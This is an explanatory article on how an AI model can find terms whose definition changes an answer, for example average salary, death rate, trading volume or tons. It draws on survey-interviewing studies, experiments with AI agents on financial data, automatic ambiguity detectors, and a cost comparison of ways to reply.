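In their first experiment, 54 people answered the same 12 questions. The researchers told one group only that definitions were available. They told another that definitions were essential, because respondents might be thinking about the question differently from the people who wrote it. The first group asked for a definition in 23% of awkward cases and the second in 83%. Accuracy was 52% in the first group and 81% in the second. People with no access to definitions scored 41%, close enough to the first group's score that the difference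 could be chance, so easy access alone did little for people who had no reason to suspect a problem.

Once people had the right definition, they mostly used it correctly. They got 90% of awkward cases right when they had asked for the definition and 35% when they answered without it. People who ask may be more careful in general, so this gap probably overstates the definition's effect, but it is consistent with the telephone results.

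People were also poor judges of their own behavior. Of the 11 who had no access to definitions, eight said afterward that they would have asked for them. But people who knew only that they could ask seldom did. If an assistant's developer asked users whether they would request a definition when they needed one, the answers could be similarly optimistic.

The warning that definitions were essential made people suspicious of everything, so they asked for definitions just as often in plain cases as in awkward ones. They moved on more quickly when they saw that a definition didn't matter, which limited the time wasted.

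A smaller hint can also make people doubt that they know a term's definition. Conrad and Schober's review describes an experiment in which researchers added one part of the official definition to the question. When that part was irrelevant to the person's scenario, such as a note that live-in servants count as living in the house, people asked for the full definition 43% of the time, compared with 25% for the original question. When the added part settled the matter, they asked 21% of the time. The irrelevant detail seems to have alerted people that "live" had a technical meaning with exceptions. That alert could be useful only because people could get the rest of the definition with one click.

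### Accuracy and satisfaction

The second web experiment, with 114 people, tested what happens when a computer volunteers definitions. Half of the participants were under 35 and half were over 65. In some versions, the computer played a tone and showed a definition if the person did nothing for a certain time, on the theory that hesitation signals confusion. The wait was either the same for everyone or adjusted to the person's age group, because older people tend to answer more slowly anyway. Afterward, participants rated the experience from 0 ("very bad") to 4 ("very good").

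| When the computer showed definitions | Accuracy in awkward cases | Satisfaction (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 24% | 2.39 |
| On request | 35% | 3.40 |
| On request, or after a fixed wait | 48% | 2.89 |
| On request, or after a wait set by age group | 58% | 2.50 |
| Always | 70% | 2.63 |

Accuracy rises steadily down the table, but satisfaction was highest for "on request", the least accurate of the four designs that offered definitions. People using it still got about two-thirds of the awkward cases wrong.

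Conrad and colleagues concluded that people want to be able to request definitions but don't welcome them unasked. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Satisfaction with unrequested definitions, whether volunteered or permanent, was slightly higher than satisfaction with none, though the differences were within the range of chance.

The high score for "on request" can't have much to do with how useful the definitions were. Older participants asked for one in only 6% of awkward cases and got 22% of those cases right, but their satisfaction followed the same pattern as that of younger participants. They apparently liked having the option even though they hardly used it.

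People notice when a definition interrupts them or tells them something they already knew, but not when they have misread a question, unless something alerts them. A participant who misreads the question and counts Linda as living at home finishes the survey believing that it went well, and rates it accordingly. Satisfaction scores therefore reflect most of the inconvenience of unneeded definitions but little of the benefit of needed ones. The same would happen with an assistant, because users who never learn of the other definition have no reason to complain.

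The averages in the table combine two age groups with different results. Adjusting the wait raised young people's accuracy from 46% to 70%, about as high as they scored with definitions always on the screen. For older people it made no reliable difference (50% and 46%), possibly because the computer waited too long before helping them. These figures are rough, because each version that offered definitions had only 10 young and 10 old people, but they suggest that hesitation is an imperfect guide to who needs a definition. A computer that relies on hesitation also misses people who are confidently wrong. In the first experiment, many people answered incorrectly before the computer had any reason to step in.

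### How often the definition matters in real households

The researchers designed half of the cases in these experiments to be awkward. In ordinary life, awkward cases might be so rare that volunteering definitions wastes time. *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) tested this by having interviewers call 227 people across the United States and ask about their own homes and purchases. Everyone had a standardized interview first. About a week later, a different interviewer asked them the same ten questions. For 118 people the second interview was also standardized, and for the other 109 the interviewer could explain the questions in any way that seemed helpful.

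One respondent said in the first interview that five people lived in the home, then mentioned a sister at college who came back for the summer. The interviewer asked how many the respondent would say lived there, and recorded five. In the second interview, the respondent said five again. This time the interviewer explained without being asked that people away at school didn't count, and the respondent changed the answer to four.

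People changed 21.8% of their answers when the second interviewer could explain the questions and 11.0% when the second interview was standardized. The changes brought their answers closer to the official definitions. When people said they had bought something in a category, the interviewer asked them to list the purchases. Of the listed purchases, 57% belonged in the category in standardized interviews, compared with 95% when interviewers could explain. Without an explanation, people listed beer and wine under "whiskey or other liquors" and counted truck rental as a moving expense, although the survey meant only professional movers.

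These figures are less direct than the laboratory ones because nobody checked the answers against receipts or visited the homes. The interviewers who could explain the terms also began by telling people that official definitions might differ from their own ideas. A similar warning raised accuracy a good deal by itself in the web experiment, so the warning may account for part of the improvement here.

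Even with that warning, and with encouragement to ask at the slightest doubt, people rarely asked. In the interviews that Conrad and Schober transcribed, respondents requested an explanation for 4% of the questions, while interviewers gave one for 87%. Of the explanations given, 96% were unrequested, and many came right after the question, before the respondent had said anything.

In 76% of the cases where an interviewer stepped in, the respondent gave the same answer as the week before, so by the standard of material ambiguity these interventions were false alarms. The median interview took nine minutes instead of five, including some time spent explaining the method. Definitions changed about 11 more answers in every hundred, so the four extra minutes produced about one more changed answer per ten-question interview.

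In their review, Conrad and Schober take that 11% as a rough estimate of how often people's circumstances make a question awkward. If the estimate is right, people answer plain cases correctly, and the telephone experiment's accuracy rates hold for awkward ones, then about eight in a hundred answers would be wrong if nobody gave definitions, and one or two if interviewers volunteered them. Giving a definition every time would prevent six or seven errors per hundred answers, but 89 of the definitions would be unnecessary. That could well be worthwhile for a statistic that affects interest rates, but it would be hard to justify in casual conversation.

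The 11% also varies with the question, and having a different definition in mind doesn't always change the answer. The review describes a study in which 125 people answered government survey questions about smoking. In 59% of cases, their idea of a term differed from the official one on at least one point. When they answered again with the definitions in front of them, 45% of those mismatches turned out to have produced an unreliable answer. Someone who has never smoked anything can answer "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" correctly whether or not they think cigars count. But 10% of respondents were wrongly classified as smokers or nonsmokers because of differing ideas of what counts as smoking a cigarette.

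Later studies have confirmed that conversational interviewing improves answers and that interviewers give some definitions needlessly. In *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020) repeated the comparison with 490 people in a national consumer survey and found that answers improved for opinion questions as well as factual ones. Interviewers who were less sensitive to nonverbal signals more often gave a definition before the respondent could speak, which neither helped nor harmed the answers. *Interviewer-respondent Interactions in Conversational and Standardized Interviewing*, an analysis of 111 face-to-face interviews in Germany, also found that interviewers explained terms to people who had shown no confusion.

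Advocates of standardized interviewing had feared that interviewers who were free to explain terms would each bias the answers in different ways. In the household survey, the definitions interviewers gave were accurate 96% of the time. West, Conrad and colleagues tested the concern in a national face-to-face survey (*Can conversational interviewing improve survey response quality without increasing interviewer effects?*, 2018). They found that explaining improved the answers without making them depend much more on who asked the questions.

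### From survey respondents to an assistant's users

In a survey, the interviewer knows the definition and the respondent knows the facts. With an assistant, the roles are partly reversed, because the user asks and the assistant supplies the facts. In both situations, neither party knows everything relevant. The telephone interviewers knew that students at college didn't count, but not whether the household had one. An assistant doesn't know what the user wants the number for. The awkward case here is a user whose purpose calls for a less usual definition. An assistant that volunteers definitions will sometimes do so unnecessarily, as the interviewers did.

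The accuracy figures don't carry over to AI assistants, because they measure agreement with an official definition. A survey agency decides what its own question means, so an answer that departs from its definition is wrong. For an assistant, the right definition is the one that serves the user, which may not be the official one. The housing survey counts a room as a bedroom if the owner designed it for sleeping, so it doesn't count a den with a bed in it. That definition is right for looking up a rent in a table based on the survey, but a family that wants to know whether six people can sleep in the house should count the den.

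Official definitions can also differ greatly from ordinary usage. In a web experiment with 1,014 people, Spiegelman and Conrad (2025), in *Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification*, defined watching television as watching programs on a television set as they are broadcast, which leaves out films, recordings and streaming. Definitions like this brought people's answers closer to what the researchers meant. But a parent who asks an assistant how much television is too much for a six-year-old is surely not asking only about live broadcasts. An assistant that applied the survey's definition would misunderstand what the parent meant, which is the kind of mistake the definitions were meant to prevent.

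Survey respondents who heard the definition could correct their answer at once because they knew the facts. But a user who learns that a figure doesn't suit them still has to ask for the right one, and the survey experiments don't measure how many people would.

The finding that people often fail to notice a definitional problem is more likely to apply to users of an assistant, though they may notice more often than survey respondents do. Respondents have little to lose from a misunderstanding because the error affects the researcher's data, whereas people looking something up will use the answer themselves. In another experiment that Conrad and Schober review, participants used a floor plan either to answer survey questions about a house or to find its rent in a table arranged by number of bedrooms. Both groups could click on "bedroom" for the definition. In awkward cases, people looking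 up the rent asked for it 47.7% of the time, compared with 23.4% for people answering the survey.

So having a stake in the answer doubled the rate of asking, but people with a stake still didn't ask in more than half of the cases where the definition mattered. The word "bedroom" on their screen was also a link to its definition, which gave them more warning than an assistant's users get. If an assistant leaves it to users to ask about definitions, many who need one probably won't ask.

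Assistants also see fewer signs of confusion. According to the review, telephone respondents in awkward cases paused longer, said "um" more often, and tended to describe their situation instead of answering yes or no. A typed question leaves out the hesitations, so the description is the sign most likely to remain. A user who writes, "My hours were cut and I can't find full-time work, so what's the unemployment rate?" has told the assistant a good deal about which rate would be useful.

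An unneeded definition from an assistant should be less of a burden than one in a survey. Interviewers in the household survey spoke the official definitions aloud, and people couldn't skip ahead. Those definitions averaged 120 words for housing questions and 34 for purchases. The sentence explaining whom U-3 counts is about 20 words long, and a reader can skip it. It also comes with the answer, whereas the pop-up definitions in the web experiment interrupted people while they were still thinking. The closest match in that experiment is the version that always showed definitions on the screen, which people liked about as much as having none.

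These comparisons can't replace a test with people who are asking an assistant for information. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) reports a web survey experiment with 1,800 people in which chatbots based on language models asked follow-up questions, either to get more detail or to confirm what the person meant. Answers became more detailed and informative, but respondents' experience was slightly worse. However, the chatbots didn't volunteer definitions, and respondents were still supplying information rather than looking for it.

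## Finding the terms whose definition changes the answer

Users often fail to notice that a term has a second definition, so an assistant can't wait for them to ask about it. It has to check before it answers, in four steps:

1. Mark the terms that the answer depends on.
2. List the readings of each term that an informed person would consider.
3. Work out the answer under each reading.
4. Compare the answers, and keep only the readings that would change the user's conclusion or next step.

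### A worked example

Suppose a user with a job offer of $60,000 asks, "What's the average salary at this company?" The company has ten employees. Nine earn $50,000, the director earns $550,000, and everyone also gets a $1,000 bonus.

The terms to mark are "average" and "salary", because a different definition of either would change the calculation. This company has a single payroll, so "company" doesn't need marking, though it could be ambiguous for a firm with subsidiaries.

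An informed person could read "average" as the mean (total pay divided by the number of employees) or the median (the pay of the person in the middle). Textbooks also count the mode, the most common value, as an average, but hardly anyone who asks about an average salary means that. "Salary" could include the bonus or exclude it.

An assistant can easily list too many readings by changing the question. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) rechecks questions from AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous Google searches, and rejects some of the supposed ambiguities. One question asks who landed the first quadruple jump in figure skating, and AmbigQA lists "the first woman" as a second reading. But the original question has one answer, and adding "woman" makes it a new question. The paper keeps "Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?" as ambiguous because botanists and cooks define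 those words differently.

The third step gives four answers to the salary question:

| | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| Median | $50,000 | $51,000 |

The $60,000 offer is below the mean and above the median, so the user could judge it poor or good depending on which average they use. The assistant should point out the difference. It doesn't need to mention the bonus, because both comparisons come out the same with or without it.

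If everyone's bonus were $15,000 instead, the median would be $50,000 without it and $65,000 with it. An offer of $60,000 with no bonus would then be above the first median and below the second, though still below both means. The definition of "salary" now changes the answer, but only if "average" means the median. An assistant that checked "salary" using only the mean would miss this. When a question has two open terms, the assistant should therefore check each combination of their definitions.

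The comparison also depends on what the user wants to do. Someone estimating the company's wage bill needs the mean, because ten times $100,000 gives the correct total of $1 million, while ten times the median gives half that. If the user mentions a job offer, the assistant can tell which comparison to make.

### A checklist for numbers

A few kinds of term cause most of the confusion over definitions, and for each kind, a few questions are usually enough to identify the possible meanings.

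| Kind of term | What to check |
|---|---|
| A rate | What does it count, out of whom, and over what period? |
| A change | Is it in percent or percentage points, relative or absolute, in total or per year? |
| A difference from a baseline | Which period or group is the starting point? |
| A unit | Do several units share the name? |

The answer to a question about a *rate*, such as the death rate of a disease, can change with the definition. In a town of 100,000 people, 8,000 catch the disease over six months, doctors diagnose 2,000 of them, and 40 die. The death rate is 2% of diagnosed patients, 0.5% of infected people and 0.04% of the town. Over a full year at the same pace, it would be 0.08% of the town. If ten of the 40 had the infection but died of something else, leaving them out lowers each of these rates by a quarter. A newly diagnosed patient and a town planner could both ask for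 "the death rate", and the figure that suits the patient is 50 times the one that suits the planner.

The most common confusion with a *change* is between percent and percentage points. When a central bank raises its interest rate from 4% to 5%, the rate goes up by one percentage point, or by 25%. Medical risks have the same problem. If a drug lowers the ten-year risk of a heart attack from 2% to 1%, the relative reduction is 50% and the absolute reduction is one percentage point, so 100 people have to take the drug for ten years to prevent one heart attack. A drug that lowers the risk from 40% to 20% also halves it, but prevents one heart attack for every five people who take it. Because "it halves your risk" describes both drugs, someone deciding whether to put up with side effects needs the absolute figure.

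The choice of *baseline* can change the answer to a question about global warming. The European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service reported that 2024 was 1.60°C warmer than the average for 1850–1900, its estimate of the preindustrial level, and 0.72°C warmer than the average for 1991–2020. The 0.88°C difference is the warming between the two reference periods. A user who has heard of the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit and reads "0.72°C above average" could conclude that the world is less than halfway to the limit. But if the user asks how much warmer 2024 was than 2023, the answer is 0.12°C with either baseline, so the assistant can leave baselines out.

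"Ton" has three common meanings. A short ton, the usual one in the United States, is 2,000 pounds, or about 907 kilograms. A long ton, the traditional British one, is 2,240 pounds, or about 1,016 kilograms. A metric ton is 1,000 kilograms. An order for 500 tons of grain could therefore mean about 454, 508 or 500 metric tons. A buyer who expected metric tons and received short ones would get 46 metric tons less than expected, or about two truckloads.

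Sometimes the definitions differ too little to mention. Suppose a British builder asks how many tons of sand a patio needs, and the answer is five. The builder could mean long tons or metric tons, but over five tons the difference is only 80 kilograms, or 1.6%. Damp sand can easily hold twice that weight in water, so the assistant should just say "five tons". The difference would matter if the builder planned to carry the sand in a truck with a limit of exactly five metric tons.

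### Trading volume that rose and fell

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) measured how much an undefined term can change a result. They gave 150 AI agents, 100 running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6, the same 2015–2024 trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The agents couldn't see each other's results. Each received the same six questions, chose how to measure the quantity in each one, wrote and ran the code, and reported how fast the quantity had changed.

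One question was "Did daily trading volume change over time?" Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it grew about 6.1% a year. The other 60 measured it in shares and found that it fell about 4.6% a year.

Both results are correct. The price of SPY roughly doubled over the period, so fewer traded shares could be worth more in total. If 100 shares trade at $200 on one day and 70 shares trade at $400 on a later day, share volume has fallen by 30% and dollar volume has risen by 40%. Dollar volume measures how much money is traded, while share volume shows how much of the fund changes hands.

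Agents that chose the same definition hardly disagreed. The interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the estimates, was 0.25 percentage points among the agents that used dollars, 0.11 among those that used shares, and 10.69 among all 150. The choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variation in the estimates.

The instructions required each agent to name its measure and give the formula, so a reader could tell which kind of volume a report used. But each agent gave one estimate per question, so a reader with a single report would see only growth or only decline. Which one they saw depended partly on the model. Opus agents chose dollar volume 80% of the time, and Sonnet agents split evenly.

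The other questions varied in how much they defined:

| Quantity | What the instructions specified | Middle half of the estimates (% a year) | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread | The gap between the best ask and the best bid price | −6.63 to −6.21 | 0.43 |
| Intraday volatility | The size of price fluctuations within a day | 3.00 to 3.54 | 0.54 |
| Market efficiency | That efficient prices follow a random walk | −0.74 to 1.70 | 2.43 |
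| Realized spread | The trade price against the midpoint "some time after the trade" | 2.33 to 7.61 | 5.28 |
| Price impact | How much prices move in response to trading | −13.23 to −2.89 | 10.34 |
| Daily trading volume | Nothing | −4.60 to 6.09 | 10.69 |

The quoted spread had the clearest definition. It is the gap between the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell and the highest price at which anyone is offering to buy, and it is a cost of trading. All 150 agents found that the spread had fallen. They could fit a trend line to either the spread or its logarithm, and that choice explains nearly all the remaining difference between their results. Few people would act differently on hearing that the spread fell by 6.6% a year instead of 6.2%, so an assistant doesn't need to mention the choice.

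The realized spread, roughly the profit of whoever quoted the price, was also defined, but incompletely. The instructions didn't specify how long "some time" was or whether larger trades should count more. Most Sonnet agents weighted all trades equally, while most Opus agents gave larger trades more weight. Weighting accounted for only about 15% of the variation, so other choices must have mattered. Still, at least nine in ten agents found an increase. An assistant can simply answer yes when a user asks whether the realized spread went up, but a user who asks by how much needs to know how the agent calculated it.

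People can therefore reach different answers even when a term is defined, and an undefined term doesn't always lead them to disagree. Volatility, described as "the size of price fluctuations within a day", could mean the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices or the variability of prices from minute to minute, yet the estimates for it were almost as close together as those for the quoted spread.

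Even the instructions for reporting results were ambiguous. The agents had to report the yearly change "in percentage points", but the example was a measure that had declined by 1.251% a year. In 2015 the quoted spread was about 0.49 basis points, or 0.0049% of the price, so it could not have fallen by six percentage points a year. Some agents reported changes in the raw measure and others reported percentages. Gao and Xiao had to run another AI agent on each of the 150 sets of results to convert them to percent a year, which cost about $240 in total.

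The spread's fall from 0.49 to 0.28 basis points can also be stated as a total, 43%, or as a yearly rate, about 6%. On a $10,000 trade, the spread fell from 49 cents to 28 cents.

Gao and Xiao next tested whether feedback would resolve the disagreement. Two AI reviewers gave each agent written comments on its report, and the agent revised its work. The interquartile range for trading volume stayed at 10.69. Each agent then saw the five highest-rated reports, of which two used dollars, two used shares and one used the number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. At the end, 88 agents were using shares, 45 dollars and 17 the number of trades. Most agents now found that volume fell, whereas most had first found that it rose, although the data and the question were the same.

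An assistant therefore can't settle a definition by taking a vote among repeated answers. Gao and Xiao recommend treating the disagreement as a warning that a question needs to be more specific, which seems better. Running 150 agents on all six questions cost $634, or a little over $4 per agent, which is cheap for a research project but far too expensive for an ordinary chat. An assistant that already suspects "volume" has two meanings needs to do only two calculations.

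### When euros or contracts make no difference

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, ran a similar experiment and also had human results. In an earlier project, 164 research teams had tested six hypotheses on 720 million trades in futures on the EURO STOXX 50, a European share index. Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 test the same hypotheses in 158 separate runs. Because the data were confidential, the model wrote code from a description of them, and the researchers ran it on their own computers.

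One hypothesis concerned the share of trading volume that came from clients rather than from firms trading for themselves. Volume could again be measured in money or in units, here euros or futures contracts. Of the AI runs, 51% used euros and 49% used contracts, while 70% of the human teams used contracts. But Huang and colleagues found that the median result was the same for both measures.

The likely reason is that a share is a ratio. If clients trade 30 of 100 contracts in a day and each contract is worth about €40,000, they also trade about €1.2 million of €4 million, which is still 30% because the price appears in both numbers and cancels out. The price doesn't cancel out in total volume, which is why the same choice reversed the answer for SPY. An assistant can skip checking a term if changing its definition would multiply both halves of a ratio by the same amount, since the result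 would stay the same.

Researchers can measure a change over time by drawing a trend line through the data or by averaging the percentage changes from one period to the next. For the two hypotheses that Huang and colleagues examined most closely, all 158 AI runs used a trend line. Only about 35% of the human teams did, and about 60% averaged the percentage changes.

These methods can give very different answers. Suppose the clients' share goes from 40% to 20% and back to 40%. The trend line is flat, but the percentage changes are −50% and +100%, which average +25% even though the share ended where it began. Huang and colleagues note that averaging percentage changes is biased when the data are daily, and that researchers should be glad the AI avoided it. The model's choice was therefore sensible, but someone who looked only at the 158 AI runs would not know that "the average change" had a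 second meaning, or that most of the human experts had used it.

### Detecting ambiguity automatically

The simplest automatic test is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Disagreement can mean that the question is unclear or that the model doesn't know the answer. To tell these causes apart, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) has a second model read the answers and judge whether the cause is the question, missing knowledge, or both. Clarifying the question greatly reduced the uncertainty when the second model had identified the question as the cause, but had little effect when it had identified missing knowledge.

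Agreement is harder to interpret. A model that settles on the same reading every time gives matching answers, which hide the ambiguity, as Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Don't You Know?* They tested 16 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on 539 clear questions and on versions of the same questions with a key detail removed. They scored each method on how well it separated good responses from bad ones, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The best method on the clear questions scored 0.64, but it scored 0.43 when the researchers mixed in the ambiguous versions. All the other methods got worse too.

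In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made small mechanical changes to questions, such as swapping a word for a dictionary synonym or turning "who" into "which person", and measured how much a model's answers varied. Having a language model reword the question before each attempt should in principle also move the answers away from the default reading, but they argue that a model has to interpret a question to reword it, and may remove the ambiguity in doing so.

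Chen and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over four datasets, the mechanical changes scored 0.62 to 0.64, depending on the model, and the best existing method for each model scored 0.57 to 0.59. On AmbigQA, two of the three models scored about 0.5. The models were small, so stronger ones may do better. Synonyms are also risky when the problem is a definition, because swapping "income" for "earnings" can drop pensions and interest from the calculation and so change the question being tested.

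#### Locating the ambiguous words

A single score for the whole question doesn't tell the assistant which term to define. ShaQ, a method that Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) present in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, gives each term its own score. It is close to an automated version of the four-step procedure:

1. A model marks the words in the question that could lead knowledgeable people to different answers.
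2. For each marked term, a model writes up to three *premises*, statements that fix one reading, such as "'average' means the median".
3. A model answers the question five times under every combination of premises.
4. A model groups answers that mean the same thing, and the program calculates how much each term contributes to the differences between the groups.

Under the prompts for the first two steps, the model should include a second premise only if it is a common interpretation and leads to a different factual answer, and should return fewer premises rather than pad the list. This is much the same test as asking which readings an informed person would consider.

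The calculation in the last step uses *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the answers are. Entropy is zero if every answer is the same and one bit if the answers split evenly between two possibilities. Lee and colleagues score a term by how much the entropy falls when a premise settles its meaning. The fall can depend on which other terms already have a fixed meaning, so they average it over the possible orders of settling them. This average is the *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of how to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. For two terms, A and B, it is:

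score of A = ½ [H(no term settled) − H(A settled)] + ½ [H(B settled) − H(both settled)]

where H is the entropy that remains, averaged over the premises.

Suppose someone asks, "Is my $60,000 offer above the average salary?", the model calculates correctly, and all premises are equally likely. With the $1,000 bonus, the answer is no for both means and yes for both medians, so the entropy is one bit. Settling the definition of "average" removes the whole bit, so "average" scores 1, while settling the definition of "salary" removes none of it, so "salary" scores 0.

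When the bonus is $15,000, the answer is yes only for the median that excludes it. One yes in four gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. Settling either term first lowers the entropy by 0.31, to 0.5, and settling it second lowers the entropy by 0.5, to zero. Each term's score is the average of these two falls, about 0.41, and the two scores add up to the total of 0.81. A simpler method, which counts only the fall when a term is settled last, would give each term 0.5, and those scores add up to 1, which is more than the total entropy.

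However, the method does not account for how far apart the answers are. Its grouping instructions put "22" and "23" in different groups, so they would also separate $100,000 from $101,000. If the user just asks for the average salary, the four figures in the table above count as four different answers, and "average" and "salary" each score one bit. Whether to include the bonus then looks as important as whether to use the mean or the median. To find out which ambiguities matter, the assistant has to compare conclusions, such as whether the offer is above average, or treat figures as equal when they are close enough for the user's purpose.

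Lee and colleagues tested ShaQ on AmbigQA and on AmbiEnt, a set of sentence pairs whose logical relation can depend on how one reads them. With GPT-4 on AmbigQA, ShaQ's AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.61 for the best alternative. With GPT-5.4 mini on AmbiEnt, it was 0.78, compared with 0.59. But when GPT-5.4 mini produced and grouped the answers on AmbigQA, an older method called ICE scored slightly higher than ShaQ (0.65 against 0.64). ICE writes several clarified versions of the whole question and compares the answers to them, without locating the ambiguous words.

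The separate scores help correct mistakes in the marking. In one AmbiEnt example, the first step wrongly marked "about two weeks" as ambiguous. Clarifying the phrase hardly changed the answers, so its score was close to zero. Lee and colleagues also had a model use the scores to rewrite ambiguous questions. The model changed 5.5 words on average when it had ShaQ's scores for individual terms, and 6.5 to 7.5 words when it had scores for the whole question. The rewrites with ShaQ also reduced the entropy of the answers the most, but only by 0.04, so the practical gain was small.

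The method needs many answers, which limits how often an assistant could use it. Two marked terms with three premises each make nine combinations and 45 answers, and a third term raises the number of answers to 135. Some combinations may also make no sense, because the model writes the premises for each term separately. Lee and colleagues suggest adding a check to remove contradictory ones.

#### Finding the answers a model can give

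Tang and colleagues observe that models differ in which readings of a question they can answer. In their example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model with information about only the 2016 film can give only one answer, although the question is still ambiguous. Tang and colleagues use *world ambiguity* for the number of correct answers to a question and *model ambiguity* for the number that a given model can supply.

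Their method for estimating model ambiguity, CircleClar, goes from answers to readings and back:

1. Ask the model six times to list every plausible answer, and merge the lists.
2. For each answer on the list, have the model write a more specific question to which that would be the only answer.
3. Put each specific question to the model ten times.
4. Keep the original answer if it comes back more often than any other, and at least six times out of ten.

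For the average salary, the model might list $50,000, $100,000 and $75,000. For $50,000, it could write "What is the median salary without bonuses?" and get $50,000 back. The $75,000 answer should fail the test because no sensible definition leads to it. Two readings that give the same answer count as one, which removes some harmless ambiguities, but $100,000 and $101,000 would still count as two answers.

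Tang and colleagues tested CircleClar with four models on three sets of questions, two on general knowledge and one of database queries. They scored each method on missing and extra answers. CircleClar did best in seven of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Its main strength is removing invented answers, which helps small models most. On 100 questions that Tang and colleagues had checked by hand, 64% of the answers it kept for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, were right, compared with 40% for ICE. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, ICE scored higher overall, 78 to 69.

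Model ambiguity is useful for deciding which answers an assistant can give, but as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out readings that the model recognizes but can't answer. These readings can still matter to the user. For example, an assistant with data on the mean salary but not the median can tell someone with a job offer that one very high salary may be pulling up the mean.

The test sets for all these detectors include few measures with competing definitions, so the scores are only a rough guide to how well the detectors would find a term like "trading volume".

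### Readings that the search misses

An assistant can't compare readings that it doesn't identify. Tang and colleagues' results show how often models miss readings. The reference list for each model contains only answers that the model reliably gives when the question spells out the reading, so an answer missing from a method's results doesn't reflect a gap in the model's knowledge. The table gives the figures for GPT-5.5 on the 100 hand-checked questions.

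| Method | Share of the known answers it found |
|---|---|
| Ask the question 50 times | 58% |
| Ask once for a list of all plausible answers | 69% |
| CircleClar | 68% |
| ICE | 85% |

Asking a model 50 times found fewer answers than asking it once for a list. A model that favors one reading tends to repeat it, whereas a request for a list leads it to produce others. ICE found more answers still, perhaps because it has the model write out the possible readings before answering. If so, an assistant has a reason to list the readings before calculating. The comparison somewhat favors ICE, because Tang and colleagues tuned one of its settings separately for each model and question set. With GPT-5.4 mini, ICE found no more answers than CircleClar did. Even ICE missed about one in seven of the answers that GPT-5.5 could give.

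Repeated samples can also agree because they share an assumption. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, all 50 Opus agents measured market efficiency with a variance ratio, which compares price movements over longer and shorter intervals. Most of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which measures whether one price movement predicts the next. Another 50 runs of Opus would probably not have revealed the alternative, but a few runs of Sonnet would have.

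A second model doesn't help if both models make the same assumption. At first, the agents running both models agreed that volatility had risen by about 3% a year, but only 1% of them had made a separate allowance for 2020 and 2022. After seeing the highest-rated reports, 96% did so, and the typical estimate dropped to 0.2% or 1.2% a year, depending on whether the agent used logarithms. The initial interquartile range for volatility was small because nearly all the agents had treated those two years like any others, so it understated how much that choice affected the estimate.

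The quoted spread is a subtler case. The instructions define it as the difference between two prices, which, taken literally, is an amount in cents. But Gao and Xiao's figures of 0.49 and 0.28 basis points express it as a fraction of the price. That fraction fell to 57% of its earlier level while the price roughly doubled, so the spread in cents must have stayed about the same or risen slightly (2 × 0.57 = 1.14). All 150 agents reported a fall, so they apparently all measured the spread relative to the price. That is reasonable for someone investing a fixed sum, but a user trading a fixed number of shares would have saved nothing.

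The checklist's question about whether a change is relative or absolute exposes this assumption, which more samples wouldn't have done. An assistant can also look up how a figure's publisher defines it. Statistical agencies and stock exchanges usually explain what their measures include, and often list the alternatives, so a short search may find a definition that the model never generates.

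## Choosing between silence, a stated assumption, several answers and a question

When the assistant finds two readings of a term that lead to different answers, it can choose how to reply by estimating how much of the user's time each kind of reply would waste on average.

### Comparing the costs

The comparison uses four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the user means a different reading from the one the assistant would pick.
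- *L* is the loss if the user gets an answer under the wrong reading and doesn't notice.
- *r* is the chance that a stated assumption makes such a user notice.
- *R* is the cost of redoing the answer after they notice.

All costs are extra time, compared with an assistant that knew from the start what the user meant.

| Reply | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Silent assumption | pL |
| Stated assumption | time to read it + p[(1 − r)L + rR] |
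| Multiple-reading answer | time to read the extra answer, plus any wait for an answer the user doesn't need |
| Clarifying question | time to read and answer it |

The bracket in the second row covers users who mean the other reading. Some miss the note and incur L, and the rest notice it and incur R.

Suppose a user writing a memo asks for the US unemployment rate, and the assistant would normally give the official one. To use illustrative numbers, there is a 30% chance that the user wants the broader rate, and correcting the memo later takes 20 minutes if they don't notice the mismatch. A sentence about whom the official rate counts takes 0.1 minutes to read. It alerts 70% of the users who wanted the broader rate, and they need one more minute to get it.

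| Reply | Calculation | Cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Silent assumption | 0.3 × 20 | 6.0 |
| Stated assumption | 0.1 + 0.3 × (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1) | 2.11 |
| Both rates | Assumed | 0.5 |
| Clarifying question | Assumed | 1 |

Giving both rates is cheapest. The question costs more because everyone has to answer it, including the 70% who wanted the official rate.

Now suppose the assistant needs 30 minutes to work out the broader rate from raw survey records while the user waits. The 70% of users who don't want that rate would wait for nothing, so giving both rates wastes an average of 0.5 + 0.7 × 30, or 21.5 minutes. Asking the question still wastes only 1 minute, so it becomes the best choice. The stated assumption stays at 2.11 minutes, because users who want the broader rate would have to wait for it anyway.

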